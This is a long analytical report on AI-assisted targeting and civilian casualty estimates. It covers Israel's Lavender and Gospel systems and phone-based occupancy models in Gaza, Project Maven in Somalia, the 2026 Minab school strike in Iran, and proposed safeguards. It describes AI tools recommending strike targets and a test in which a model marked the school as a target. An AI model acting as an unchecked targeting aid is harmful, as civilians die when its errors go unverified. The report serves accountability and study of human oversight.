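Israel keeps its rules of engagement secret, so most of what is publicly known about casualty limits and estimates in Gaza comes from soldiers and officials who spoke to journalists anonymously. They describe limits much like the American cutoff. They also describe a quick way of estimating how many people were in a house, based on mobile phone signals across the whole neighbourhood. Journalists have also seen some military documents, and the Israeli military has confirmed a few points and denied others.

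### The reports and their sources

The first detailed accounts came from +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call. *‘A mass assassination factory’*, published in November 2023, drew on accounts from seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community. *‘Lavender’* (2024) drew on accounts from six intelligence officers who had served in the war. The Guardian ran a story at the same time as *‘Lavender’*, but Fortune (2024) notes that +972 had shared its accounts with the newspaper, so its story is not a separate confirmation.

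Two American newspapers published investigations in December 2024. For *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians*, Kingsley (2024) and his *New York Times* colleagues interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, including more than 25 who had helped to vet, approve or strike targets. They also reviewed dozens of military records and checked the orders with officers who knew their content. The *Washington Post*, whose investigation the NZ Herald reprinted, interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the software and obtained documents. +972 Magazine's *Israel is falsely designating Gaza areas as empty in order to bomb them*, published in mid-2025, relies mainly on two intelligence sources.

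Readers can't tell whether the same officer spoke to more than one outlet, so agreement between the reports is weaker evidence than it seems. However, the *Times* had too many sources for shared ones to explain all of the agreement. Much of the other coverage, including Israel Hayom (2024) and a Reuters story published by GMA Network, *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza assault*, adds no confirmation because it only relays what the *Times* found.

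### Where the casualty estimate entered

Most accounts mention two programs. Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) recommended buildings to strike, and Lavender listed people suspected of belonging to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. According to +972 Magazine's sources, Lavender flagged a man, an officer briefly checked the match, and tracking software sent an alert when the man entered his family home. Staff then chose a bomb and compared the expected civilian deaths with the limit.

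Five sources for the 2023 article said the number appeared in the target file under "collateral damage". Two people told the *Washington Post* that software derived such estimates from drone images and from phones connecting to mobile masts. In *Israel's Targeting AI*, written before the Lavender report, Noah Sylvia, a researcher at the British defence institute RUSI, doubted that Gospel could produce complete targets with casualty estimates attached. He thought it more likely that software found patterns and people created the targets. A later RUSI commentary, *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, says that the new reporting challenged many assumptions and that nobody can fully judge the claims without access to the systems.

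The military disputes the description of Lavender. It told the Guardian, in a reply quoted in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. The Washington Times (2024) quotes a broader denial that the military uses AI to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether someone is one. UPI (2024) reports that a spokesman, Nadav Shoshani, also defended the use of Lavender.

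In the *Times*, 16 soldiers and officials described Lavender as one of several databases of suspects' phone numbers and addresses, which gives the word "database" some support. But three people told the *Post* that Lavender scored each person's likelihood of membership, as +972 had reported. The best evidence against the broader denial is a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University by "Colonel Yoav", an Israeli officer who headed the AI centre of Unit 8200, the signals intelligence unit. He said his staff ranked people by how closely they resembled known militants and then set a threshold, and that humans made the final decisions. +972 does not quote him naming Lavender, and his examples came from fighting in 2021.

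One of +972's sources described a typical calculation as one Hamas operative plus 10 civilians, which becomes 11 civilians and no operative if the target has been misidentified. Sources told +972 that a manual check of several hundred names found Lavender right 90 percent of the time, and that it flagged as many as 37,000 people. At that rate, about 3,700 people would have been misidentified. One officer said that staff lowered the threshold on days when they ran short of targets, so the actual error rate may have been higher. The military denied that such a kill list existed.

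### The limits for junior and senior targets

Accounts of the prewar limits differ. Kingsley reports that officers approved many earlier strikes only after concluding that no civilians would be hurt, sometimes accepted up to five deaths, and rarely accepted 10 or more. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the military, told the *Post* that in 2014 the accepted figure was one civilian for a high-level target. In 2023, one of +972's sources put the figure for a senior official in past operations at dozens. Perhaps Mimran was describing the usual rule and the other source was describing exceptions.

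The *Times* reported that at 1 pm on 7 October 2023, Israel's military leadership issued an order that let mid-ranking officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike. Israeli protocols had four limits on civilian deaths (zero, five, 10 and 20), and the order made the highest one standard and widened the set of targets to include the lowest-ranking fighters. Officers needed a senior commander's approval only if the target was too close to a sensitive site such as a school, and commanders regularly gave it.

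This is the best-supported claim about the limits. Eight months earlier, one of +972's sources had put the figure for junior targets at 20 and another at 15. Breaking the Silence, an Israeli organisation that collects soldiers' testimonies, told the *Post* that the figure was about 15. The military acknowledged to the *Times* that its rules of engagement changed after 7 October but did not confirm a number. It insisted that its methods were lawful. An anonymous senior officer said the leadership had believed that Israel faced an existential threat.

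| Period | Reported limit without special permission | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Before 7 October 2023 | Often 0, sometimes 5, rarely 10 or more | Kingsley |
| From 7 October | 20 | Kingsley, from a military order |
| First weeks, junior targets | 15, then 5, then higher again | One officer, to +972 Magazine |
| From 5 November | 10 for low-ranking militants who posed no imminent threat to troops | Kingsley |
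| By late January 2024 | 10 for most strikes, with an exception for the most senior commanders | Kingsley |

The officer in the third row, whom +972 calls B., recalled that the limit dropped to five after the first week. The *Times* does not report this drop. Some units may have had tighter limits than the general order allowed, or B. may have misremembered. He said the lower limit made it "really difficult for us to attack", because a whole family at home was enough to exceed it. If he is right, the lower limit stopped some strikes.

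The Israeli limits, as the *Times* describes them, count only deaths, while the American estimate also counts injured people. A limit of 20 in Gaza therefore allowed more harm than an American cutoff of 20 would have.

The accepted numbers were far higher for senior Hamas commanders. Four officers involved in choosing targets told the *Times* that senior generals, or sometimes political leaders, occasionally approved strikes that endangered more than 100 civilians. Three of them said one such strike targeted Ibrahim Biari, who was killed in late October 2023. Airwars estimated that the attack killed at least 125 other people. B. told +972 Magazine that his unit knew a 2 December strike on another commander, Wisam Farhat, would kill more than 100 civilians.

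The highest figure has less support, as it comes from a single source, who told +972 that the military accepted about 300 civilian deaths to kill Ayman Nofal, a brigade commander, on 17 October. A resident recalled about 50 bodies and 200 wounded on the first day, but the digging went on for five days, so his count doesn't show whether the forecast of 300 deaths was accurate.

The sources and the military disagree most sharply about whether anyone weighed each strike separately. +972's sources said that the limit for junior targets applied whatever the man's rank or importance, and that nobody compared the value of killing him with the harm to civilians. One of them, A., said that in practice proportionality "did not exist". The military replied that officers examine each target individually and do not attack when the expected harm would be excessive. Both accounts could be accurate if the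 written procedure required a separate judgement and some officers treated the limit as a substitute for it. Critics saw the same danger in the American cutoff, and +972's sources are officers describing it from their own experience of working under a limit.

### The daily limit

According to the *Times*, a second order, issued at 10:50 pm on 8 October, allowed strikes in Gaza to endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total. Military officials told the newspaper that the order was a precaution meant to cap the number of strikes, and their explanation suggests that the order was genuine. Michael Schmitt, the law professor, warned that mid-ranking officers might read the limit as a quota to fill. The leadership removed it two days later.

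Unlike a limit per strike, a daily total restricts the sum, and this one could have been a serious restriction. At 20 expected deaths each, 25 strikes would have used up the day's allowance. The military said it bombed 2,687 targets in the first five days, or about 537 a day, so an allowance of 500 would have required an average estimate below one:

500 ÷ 537 = 0.93 civilians per target

An average that low is possible in theory. The military classed half of those targets as "power targets", mostly high-rises and public buildings. According to +972 Magazine's sources, earlier protocols allowed attacks on these only when they were empty, though residents' testimony suggests this changed after 7 October. A method that missed residents would also have made it easier to stay within 500.

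### Estimating occupancy from phones

For the most careful estimates, officers sometimes hacked a target's phone to listen to the people around him, or tried to trace the phones of everyone known to have lived in the building before the war, which could take more than an hour. Seven officials and soldiers told the *Times* that staff often lacked the time or resources for this, particularly when the target was a junior militant.

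Instead, according to 17 soldiers and officials, they routinely used a statistical model. The military divided Gaza into 620 sectors, most of them a few city blocks in size. It compared phone and Wi-Fi use in each sector with pre-war levels to estimate what share of the residents remained, and officers then assumed that the same share remained in every building:

people in the building = pre-war residents × share of the sector's residents still there

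Two sources told +972 Magazine in 2025 that if a house had 10 residents before the war and the system estimated that 80 percent of the area's residents had left, it showed two people in the house. They said that evacuation tables marked an area green when 20 percent or less of its population remained, and that Khan Younis was green although many people were plainly still there.

A soldier described a cruder estimate to the *Washington Post*. His unit had to assess about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. It counted the people in a district by their phones and divided that count by the number thought to live there. If the result was 25 percent or less, the building turned green and the file could go to a commander. He objected that the count missed young children, who have no phones.

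That objection is serious for his version but less so for the one in the *Times*. Suppose 1,000 people live in a district and own 400 phones. If 600 of them stay, with 240 of the phones, his formula divides 240 phones by 1,000 residents and gives 24 percent. The building turns green although 60 percent of the residents are still there. Dividing by the 400 pre-war phones instead gives the correct 60 percent. His unit may have made a correction that he didn't mention. A percentage also doesn't show how many people remain, since a quarter of a tower with 200 residents is 50 people.

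Both versions fail when phones stop working, which happened often during power cuts and network failures. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four Israeli digital tools, including one for monitoring evacuation, relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. In an accompanying release, *Gaza: Israeli Military's Digital Tools Risk Civilian Harm*, the organization judged phone location data too inaccurate to inform military decisions, especially after the damage to Gaza's communications.

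### When displaced families share a house

Even with perfect phone data, the model underestimates the number of people in a house where many have gathered. In an invented example, a sector has 40 houses, and 10 people lived in each before the war. Of those 400 people, 80 remain, so the model correctly calculates that 20 percent are left and assigns two people to each house. But 60 of them have moved into one house because it has a well.

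| Type of house | Number of houses | Estimate for each | People actually in each |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Crowded | 1 | 2 | 60 |
| Still lived in by a few people | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Empty | 29 | 2 | 0 |

The total of 80 is correct, but the estimate for the crowded house is 58 people too low, so it would fall within a limit of 20 or even five. If half of the remaining phones had no power, the model would calculate that only 10 percent of people were left and estimate one person in each house.

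The empty houses don't balance this error, because the military was looking for people at home. Suppose that it follows one of the 80 people, chosen at random, to the place where they sleep. The chance that this is the crowded house is 60 in 80, so the average number of people in the house is:

(60/80 × 60) + (20/80 × 2) = 45.5

The model's estimate would still be two. The real gap may be smaller, since militants may avoid crowded houses or families may turn them away. But any method that spreads people evenly over a sector will tend to underestimate the number of people in occupied houses.

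Something similar happened to the Malaka family in Zeitoun, on the edge of Gaza City. Kingsley reports that 16 of them lived in their three-storey house before the war and that dozens of relatives then moved in. When a strike hit the house on 16 November 2023, 52 people were inside, and two surviving brothers counted at least 42 dead. The military said it had been aiming at a tunnel. The estimate for this strike is not public. Because most of the neighbourhood had left, the formula would have given only a handful of people. Even if nobody had left Zeitoun, it would have given 16, still within the limit of 20.

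Two senior US military officials told the *Times* that American special operations officers repeatedly warned their Israeli counterparts about the model's accuracy, starting in November 2023. Internal Israeli assessments show that air force analysts urged colleagues to use more drone surveillance to check for civilians, but that little or nothing changed for several weeks. The Israeli military did not address questions about the model in its statement to the *Times*.

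Nobody seems to have measured how large the errors were. Eleven officers involved in choosing targets said that the military rarely tried to count dead civilians after a strike, and +972's sources said the same in 2025. That year, +972 also reported that three times as many civilians died at a recently bombed school as the military had estimated were there. A single school can't show the average error, but this estimate was too low, as the example predicts for a shelter.

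### How long officers spent on checks

B. told +972 Magazine that he spent 20 seconds on each junior target that Lavender flagged, just long enough to confirm from the voice that the person was male. This is the best-known figure, but it covers only the identity check. Collateral damage still had to be examined afterward, and B. did not say how long that took, although he said that in the first week staff "didn't really count people" in each house.

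Other accounts describe wide variation in how recommendations were checked. The *Post* reports that vetting a recommendation from Gospel or Lavender took between three minutes and five hours. Two people told the paper that at the start of the war, the military began requiring one piece of human intelligence for a Lavender match instead of two. A soldier said that some poorly trained troops in the Gaza division attacked people without any corroboration. At least eight officers told the *Times* that the amount of checking varied by unit, and three said that in some units a listing in Lavender was enough.

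The military has consistently described a stricter procedure. It told +972 that an analyst must independently verify that each target is legitimate, and it told the *Times* that superiors would have overruled anyone who relied on Lavender alone. It told the Associated Press, in a statement carried by Fortune (2025), that analysts examine targets together with high-ranking officers and weigh the military advantage against the collateral damage. It also said that AI tools produce more targets "but not at the expense of accuracy". These statements are evidence of the rules, and the soldiers' accounts are evidence that some units broke them or had permission to work differently, but neither shows how common the short checks were.

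The pace of the campaign makes short checks plausible. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said on the record that the military used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and that its new system produced 100 a day in 2021. The military reported attacking 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war, about one every three and a half minutes. The Israeli historian Adam Raz calculated a peak rate of two a minute, which can only describe short bursts because it would amount to 2,880 a day.

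Haste also made good estimates go out of date. Eight officers told the *Times* that hours often passed between the assessment of civilian risk and the strike. In mid-November 2023, the air force attacked a money changer linked to Islamic Jihad seven hours after officers last checked where he was and who was with him. He had left by then, and the strike killed two women.

### Why the causes are hard to separate

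Within days of 7 October, the Israeli military raised its limit on civilian casualties, widened the range of targets, attacked faster and largely stopped firing warning shots at roofs. In the first two weeks, 90 percent of the munitions it dropped were 1,000- or 2,000-pound bombs. Any of these changes could have increased civilian deaths on its own.

Airwars documented 136 strikes in October 2023 that each killed at least 15 people. When a strike killed 15 civilians, the officer may have expected 15 deaths and accepted them, or may have expected two because the estimate was wrong. The limit on expected civilian deaths mattered most in the first case. Someone who knows only the death toll cannot tell which happened, and the estimates for these strikes are secret.

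The insiders disagree about which was more common. One of +972 Magazine's sources in 2023 said the military knew exactly how much collateral damage to expect in every home, and Sylvia likewise argued that Israel's surveillance gave it near-complete knowledge of each target. The officers who described the phone model to the *Times* thought it often missed people. Both views may be partly right, because a file compiled before the war could have been accurate until families began to move. The sources for +972's 2025 article knew the estimates were false, but several blamed the lenient policy for most of the killing.

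The effect of the software is just as uncertain. The military told the *Post* that its tools had, if anything, reduced collateral damage, but it gave no figures. Even complete records would not divide the harm neatly, because the number of strikes multiplies the deaths in each. In an invented campaign, 100 strikes kill two civilians each, for a total of 200. If faster targeting raises the number of strikes to 500, the total is 1,000. If a higher limit instead raises the deaths per strike to eight, the total is 800. Both changes together give 4,000:

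500 × 8 = 4,000

That is 3,800 more deaths than before, but the two changes would have added only 800 and 600 on their own. The other 2,400 deaths result from the two changes together, so neither the software nor the limit alone accounts for them.

The Israeli military halved the civilian casualty limit for many junior targets in November 2023, and its use of munitions fell from nearly 15,000 a month in October and November to under 2,500 a month from February to May 2024. Over the same months, ground troops moved through Gaza and most of its people fled their homes. Any of these changes could explain a fall in monthly deaths. To separate their effects, an investigator would need to know, for each strike, the limit in force, the casualty estimate and how staff made it, the tool that proposed the target, and the number of people killed. The military would have to release the first three, and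 according to its own officers, it seldom counted the dead.

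## What is known about AI-assisted US strikes in Somalia and Iran?

The US military rarely discloses which of its strikes used AI, so outsiders have had to find other ways to study them. For Somalia, a researcher compared the record of strikes before and after an AI tool was introduced. For Iran, journalists reconstructed one disastrous strike, relying mostly on anonymous officials.

### Somalia before and after Maven

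According to Manson's book on Project Maven, the military brought the project's computer vision to Baledogle, an air base in Somalia where US special forces were stationed, in December 2017. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) compares Airwars' records of alleged US strikes in the two years before that date with those in the two years after. The Intercept published the same analysis under the title *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. The counts below come from a summary of the analysis by the news site Bot Mutiny, *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026). The deaths per strike and the ratios are calculated from those counts.

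| | Two years before | Two years after | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 | 3.2 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | At least 1.4 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The additional strikes therefore account for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the other 19 come from the higher toll per strike.

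The higher toll per strike could be due to chance. About nine of 64 strikes (one in seven) harmed civilians in one period, and about 31 of 153 (one in five) did in the other. If the underlying risk of harming civilians had not changed, a gap at least this large would still appear more than a quarter of the time. The strikes that harmed civilians killed a similar number of people on average in both periods, between two and three.

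The counts also depend on which reports Airwars includes. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* gives 91 to 167 civilian deaths since 2007 from incidents where Airwars rates the reporting as fair or US forces have confirmed the harm. The two periods in Shabibi's analysis have a combined minimum of 104, which is above the campaign-wide minimum of 91, so the analysis probably includes some weaker reports. Airwars lists those separately as 244 to 407 alleged deaths. The US military has confirmed five deaths since 2007, too few for any comparison.

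### The rules changed as well

In March 2017, about eight months before Maven arrived, President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities". Until then, US forces had needed near certainty that the target was present and that the strike would not harm civilians. The Intercept (2020) reported that the designation removed that requirement. Officers lower in the chain of command could now approve strikes, and the military increasingly used private contractors.

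An earlier change came in 2016, when the Obama administration began to allow airstrikes to protect American and African troops fighting the armed group al-Shabab, according to The War Horse, a news site on military affairs. Staff no longer had to show that a target posed an immediate threat to an American.

Both changes fall within the "before" period, which makes the comparison hard to interpret. About 16 months of that period were under the near-certainty rule and about eight were under the looser one, which also covered the whole "after" period. The new rules could have produced more strikes and more deaths per strike even without Maven.

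Shabibi names these other causes and calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions. The article also finds no evidence for advocates' claims that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is a fair reading of the figures, but they can't show that Maven increased harm either. If the software helped crews avoid harming some civilians, the toll might have been higher without it.

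Starting the comparison in April 2017 would remove most of the problem with the rules, but it would leave only eight months of strikes before Maven. A better test would compare strikes that used Maven with strikes from the same months that did not, but the Pentagon would have to disclose which strikes used it. Even that comparison could be skewed if commanders used the software mainly for the hardest targets.

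Maven could have raised the death toll without misidentifying anyone. The project aimed partly to find more targets and speed up targeting, and most of the additional deaths came from an increase in the number of strikes. There is also some reason to worry about mistakes. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars, and she writes that "the operational risks of messing up weren't as high". Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war.

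The most direct reported link between a Maven detection and civilian deaths comes from Syria. During the 2019 raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle near the village of Barisha that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and blew off a third man's arm. The survivor, Barakat, told NPR that they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If Barakat is right, Maven detected the vehicle correctly, but people misjudged who was in it. Better detection gives people more such judgments to make.

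### The school in Minab

The United States and Israel began their war on Iran on 28 February 2026. That morning a US missile strike hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) puts the time at about 10:45, citing the provincial governor. The published death tolls are all above 150, but they differ:

- OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026), an NPR report, gives at least 165 civilians.
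- Military Times, citing UN and Iranian officials, gives at least 168 people, more than 100 of them under 12.
- Barnes, Schmitt and colleagues, in *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*, a *New York Times* report, cite Iranian officials for at least 175, most of them children.
- Iranian state media, as reported by Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, a CNN article, give 168 children and 14 adults.
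- Amnesty International, as cited in Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*, gives 156 people, including 120 children.

The number 168 is a total in one account and a count of children in another, so somebody may have confused the two.

The school building once belonged to a base of the Revolutionary Guard's navy. Satellite images show that a fence or wall went up between the school and the base sometime between 2013 and 2016. Barnes and colleagues report that watchtowers also disappeared, three public entrances opened, a sports field appeared on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink. It is unclear exactly when the school opened, but by 2026 it had a website and was active on social media, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings.

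### An old record and a long target list

According to people briefed on the military's preliminary findings, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) supplied data that labelled the school building as a military target. Officers at Central Command used that data to create the strike coordinates. When DIA data is old, intelligence officers are expected to check it against newer imagery. Barnes and colleagues report that investigators did not yet know why nobody had checked.

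The fullest explanation, though still a partial one, comes from a September 2026 Bloomberg investigation that drew on more than two dozen current and former officials. According to the Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, which relays its findings, an analyst had noted changes at the site in 2019, but in a system separate from the main targeting database, which continued to list a Revolutionary Guard facility. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites a CNN source who said that a surveillance tool had picked up the changes. In both accounts, the information never reached the main database.

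Three sources also told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development software carried alerts that intelligence on Iranian targets was years out of date, and that senior commanders went ahead anyway. Two of them said the reason was "expediency". *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) adds that analysts updated mobile and more threatening sites first and left fixed ones largely unverified. That order makes sense if the main worry is that a missile launcher will move, but it is much less safe for buildings whose use may have changed.

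The alerts may have given commanders little information about this particular site. CNN reported that much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was more than ten years old. If most records carried the same alert, it would not have distinguished the school from hundreds of real bases. The alerts should still have led to a general check, or at least to a new image of each site.

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the attack on Iran, an average of one every 86 seconds. Many people had prepared the target list in advance, so they had more than 86 seconds to review each target. But The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* reports that diplomatic talks collapsed shortly before the attack, leaving only days to assess and approve all the targets.

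At this scale, even a rare error becomes likely. Suppose that one record in 500 wrongly lists a civilian building as military. A list of 1,000 targets would then contain two such buildings on average, and the chance of at least one would be about 86 percent:

1 − (499 ÷ 500)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.86

*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary that links to a Reuters report, gives a total of 13,500 US strikes in the campaign. If that total is right and each strike had a different target, a hypothetical error rate of 0.2% would produce about 27 mistaken strikes, even though it would look excellent in a test of the database.

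Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit planned targets differs from acting in haste in an emergency, especially when a country starts the operation by choice. This matters for the legal duty to take feasible precautions, because a government that chooses when to begin a war can usually take another day to check a building, while a crew under fire may not have time. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence itself shows a failure to take all feasible precautions.

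### What Maven and Claude reportedly did

In March, officials told Barnes and colleagues that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and that they thought it was an ordinary human mistake. A week later, former military officials and people familiar with the campaign gave a similar account in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). They said that Central Command staff have compiled lists of fixed targets over decades, and that people gather the intelligence and study the images. They believed those people had either missed the school or failed to add it to the database.

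A similar error occurred without AI in 1999, when US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had used outdated maps and mistaken the building for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, and military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site.

The Bloomberg investigation casts doubt on the claim that only people were at fault. It found that staff processed the Minab site through Maven, which listed it among the recommended targets for the first day. Officials familiar with the Pentagon's inquiry said that some Central Command personnel trusted the software too much and expected it to catch outdated or contradictory intelligence. People maintained the faulty record, but if the officials are right, this expectation may have kept personnel from checking it. This resembles an error of omission caused by automation bias.

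It is hard to reconcile with CNN's account, in which software did raise alarms and commanders disregarded them. Public reports do not explain the discrepancy. The alerts may have appeared in a different program from the one most staff used, or different people may have made different mistakes.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that no evidence showed its software was at fault. People familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is responsible for the data. After the strike, the company reportedly added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. The addition suggests that such a check was technically possible, though it is not an admission of fault.

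Accounts of Claude's part in the campaign vary. Barnes and colleagues write that it works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers, but does not directly create targets. Albergotti describes it as summarising documents. In *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, another CNN article, Lyngaas cites several sources who said that AI tools such as Claude sifted data and flagged potential targets for commanders. These accounts are compatible, because a summary of many documents can draw attention to a place. None of the reports shows that Claude handled the record for the school.

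Albergotti also argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because a closer look at satellite images or a simple internet search would have revealed the school. A test by the research group Vals AI gives reason to doubt the claim about satellite images. Albeu's *Sistemet e inteligjencës artificiale do të godisnin shkollat, mjekët ndihmës dhe civilët* reports that the researchers gave current models satellite images of Minab from 2024 and 2025 and asked them to mark military targets. One image showed a playground with children. Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school building as a target in 69 percent of ordinary runs, although results varied considerably between developers.

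That model came out months after the strike, and the test did not reproduce the military's software or procedures, so its result is not evidence of what happened in February. The test does show that a newer image is not enough if the system reading it mistakes a building beside a base for part of it. The internet search is the stronger half of Albergotti's argument because the school's own website would have been independent evidence.

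### What an estimate could have caught

No collateral damage estimate for the Minab strike appears to be public. The reports describe estimating civilian harm as a normal step in approving a target, but they don't say whether staff did so for this building, what number they reached or whether any cutoff applied. They also don't name the officer who approved the strike.

If the staff followed something like the 2015 method, a correct calculation could have produced an estimate of zero civilian casualties, because the formula counts nobody inside a building that everyone believes to be purely military. A more accurate population table would not have changed the estimate, because the analyst would have had no reason to look up the density for a school.

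The usual ways of reducing harm would also have failed. A smaller warhead or a delay fuze protects people near the target but not those inside it. A night attack would probably have spared the children, but planners compare day and night casualty estimates only if they expect civilians to be there at some hour.

Parts of the process around the estimate offered a chance to find the mistake, such as the 2015 rules on warning about old images and on searching around every aimpoint for civilian buildings. The school stood less than 100 yards from the base that US forces were attacking. The database listed it as a military building, but an analyst who studied a recent image while estimating harm from those strikes might have noticed the sports field and the separate entrances.

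A school in ordinary use is not a lawful target, whatever the casualty estimate and whoever approves the attack. If someone had recognised the school, it would therefore have been wrong to estimate casualties and refer the strike to a higher authority. Military experts told Albergotti that staff would instead have removed the school from the target list.

### Human approval

When asked about AI in the campaign, officials say that humans make the decisions. "We follow the law and humans make decisions," Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee in the spring of 2026. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, has said that people keep final authority over what to attack and when. A Pentagon official told Lyngaas that the human operator and the chain of command are responsible for lawful use. The Defense Department's 2023 directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment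 over the use of force" but does not specify which levels are appropriate.

Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders all reportedly helped review the Minab target and remained highly confident that it was military. They appear to have relied on the same wrong classification, so each approval added little independent evidence. Bloomberg's sources said that no specialist in civilian harm looked at the site. Such a review was optional, and Central Command's civilian harm team had shrunk from ten people to one.

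Cooper's predecessor, the retired general Michael Kurilla, said in April that Central Command had built a system that could strike "over a thousand targets every 24 hours", and that Cooper was using it against Iran. Lyngaas writes that more data required more people to review and approve targets. Published accounts do not give the number of reviewers or the time they spent on each target. Those figures would reveal more about human control than the fact that someone approved the strike.

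### The inquiries

Within a week of the strike on the school, the military had completed the first two stages of its battle damage assessment, which indicated that the United States was responsible. In the third stage, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, study all the relevant intelligence. Cohen's sources said nobody had ordered this stage by early July, which they called unprecedented for such a notable strike. A US official replied that a separate, independent investigation was meant to replace it.

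That investigation, led by a general from outside Central Command, produced a report in April, which Central Command has held since. The official told Cohen that the report was delayed because failures going back years had to be examined. Other sources said the command had "locked down" the interviews, so officers still planning strikes on Iran could not learn from them.

Congress has pressed for answers with little success. In March, 46 Senate Democrats and more than 120 House Democrats wrote to the Pentagon, and the House letter asked whether Maven had helped identify the school as a target. The Pentagon declined to answer publicly while the investigation continued. According to Common Dreams' *US Strike on Iranian School Came After Commanders 'Bypassed Warnings'*, Representative Adam Smith asked Cooper at a May hearing why the United States had not accepted responsibility. In July, about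 two dozen Democratic senators demanded an unclassified account.

President Trump first blamed Iran for the strike. In June he said that "mistakes are made", and in July he said old intelligence might have been the cause but doubted there could be a conclusive report. The Associated Press (2026) reported that month that his administration had not directly accepted blame.

Officials told Bloomberg that by September the inquiry had effectively been finished for several months, but the Pentagon had not released its findings. A UN investigation found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike and another US attack on the same day were war crimes, and that the failure to verify the school's status "went beyond negligence".

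## Which safeguards have been proposed, and do they work?

Researchers, lawyers and officials have proposed many safeguards for casualty estimates and for the people who rely on them, but militaries have published almost no tests of these safeguards. For some, the best evidence comes from studies of students in a laboratory or pilots in a simulator, and its relevance depends on how closely those tasks resemble approving a strike.

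### Correcting the estimate

The easiest change is to the display. In the rocket case, the screen could show "0 to 6, building record from 2019" instead of "2". Joslyn and LeClerc (2012), in *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions*, asked people to decide whether to treat roads against ice. People made better decisions when they saw the probability of freezing as well as a single temperature, and a wrong forecast damaged their trust less. But weather forecasters can calculate such probabilities from long records of forecasts and outcomes. Without similar records for strikes, a casualty range would be a guess, even though it would look like a measurement.

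If the estimate is a range, commanders also need a rule for which figure in it to compare with the cutoff. With a cutoff of five, the commander may approve the strike if the rule uses the middle of the range, but must refer it if the rule uses the top. Using the top would catch more underestimates, but it would also send many more strikes that would harm no civilians to senior officers who have limited time.

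Words for certainty can also be vague. "Probably empty" might mean 60 percent certain to an intelligence analyst and 95 percent to the officer who reads it. The Pentagon's 2022 action plan on civilian harm told the Joint Staff to standardise these terms. The Pentagon's Inspector General (Department of War Inspector General, 2026) concluded that the Joint Staff's work on this might not meet the plan's intent, but the Joint Staff disagreed.

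Calculating an honest range requires comparing past estimates with actual casualties, and US policy comes close to requiring this comparison. The Department of Defense's *DoDI 3000.17* (2023), which covers most operations in which force could harm civilians, requires commands to assess possible harm, document the causes and use what they learn in later planning. In July 2024, the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued their own instruction on reducing and responding to civilian harm, CJCSI 5840.01. A notice from the same year, CJCSN 3162, has the same number as their series on combat assessment, which is the process of judging a strike's effects.

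These rules have not produced a public error rate. The Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2026) lists six purposes for the assessments under DoDI 3000.17, and measuring the error in the casualty estimate is not one of them. A command could therefore record that a strike killed 10 people and explain why, without checking whether the staff had estimated two deaths.

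The same annual report shows how poor the data for comparing estimates with actual casualties can be. It attributes 153 deaths and 243 injuries to three strikes in Yemen in April 2025, but does not give the estimates made beforehand. The units involved conducted no site visits or witness interviews because the area was contested. For the strike near Saada, the table lists 68 killed and 47 injured, which is consistent with the totals, but the text below it reverses the two numbers.

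The counts can also change years later. In 2025, after civil society organisations supplied new information, US Africa Command re-examined video of a 2018 strike in Somalia and conducted more interviews. It concluded that the strike had killed a teenage boy, in addition to the two civilian deaths it had already acknowledged. Updating a model with early counts that are too low can make its errors permanent.

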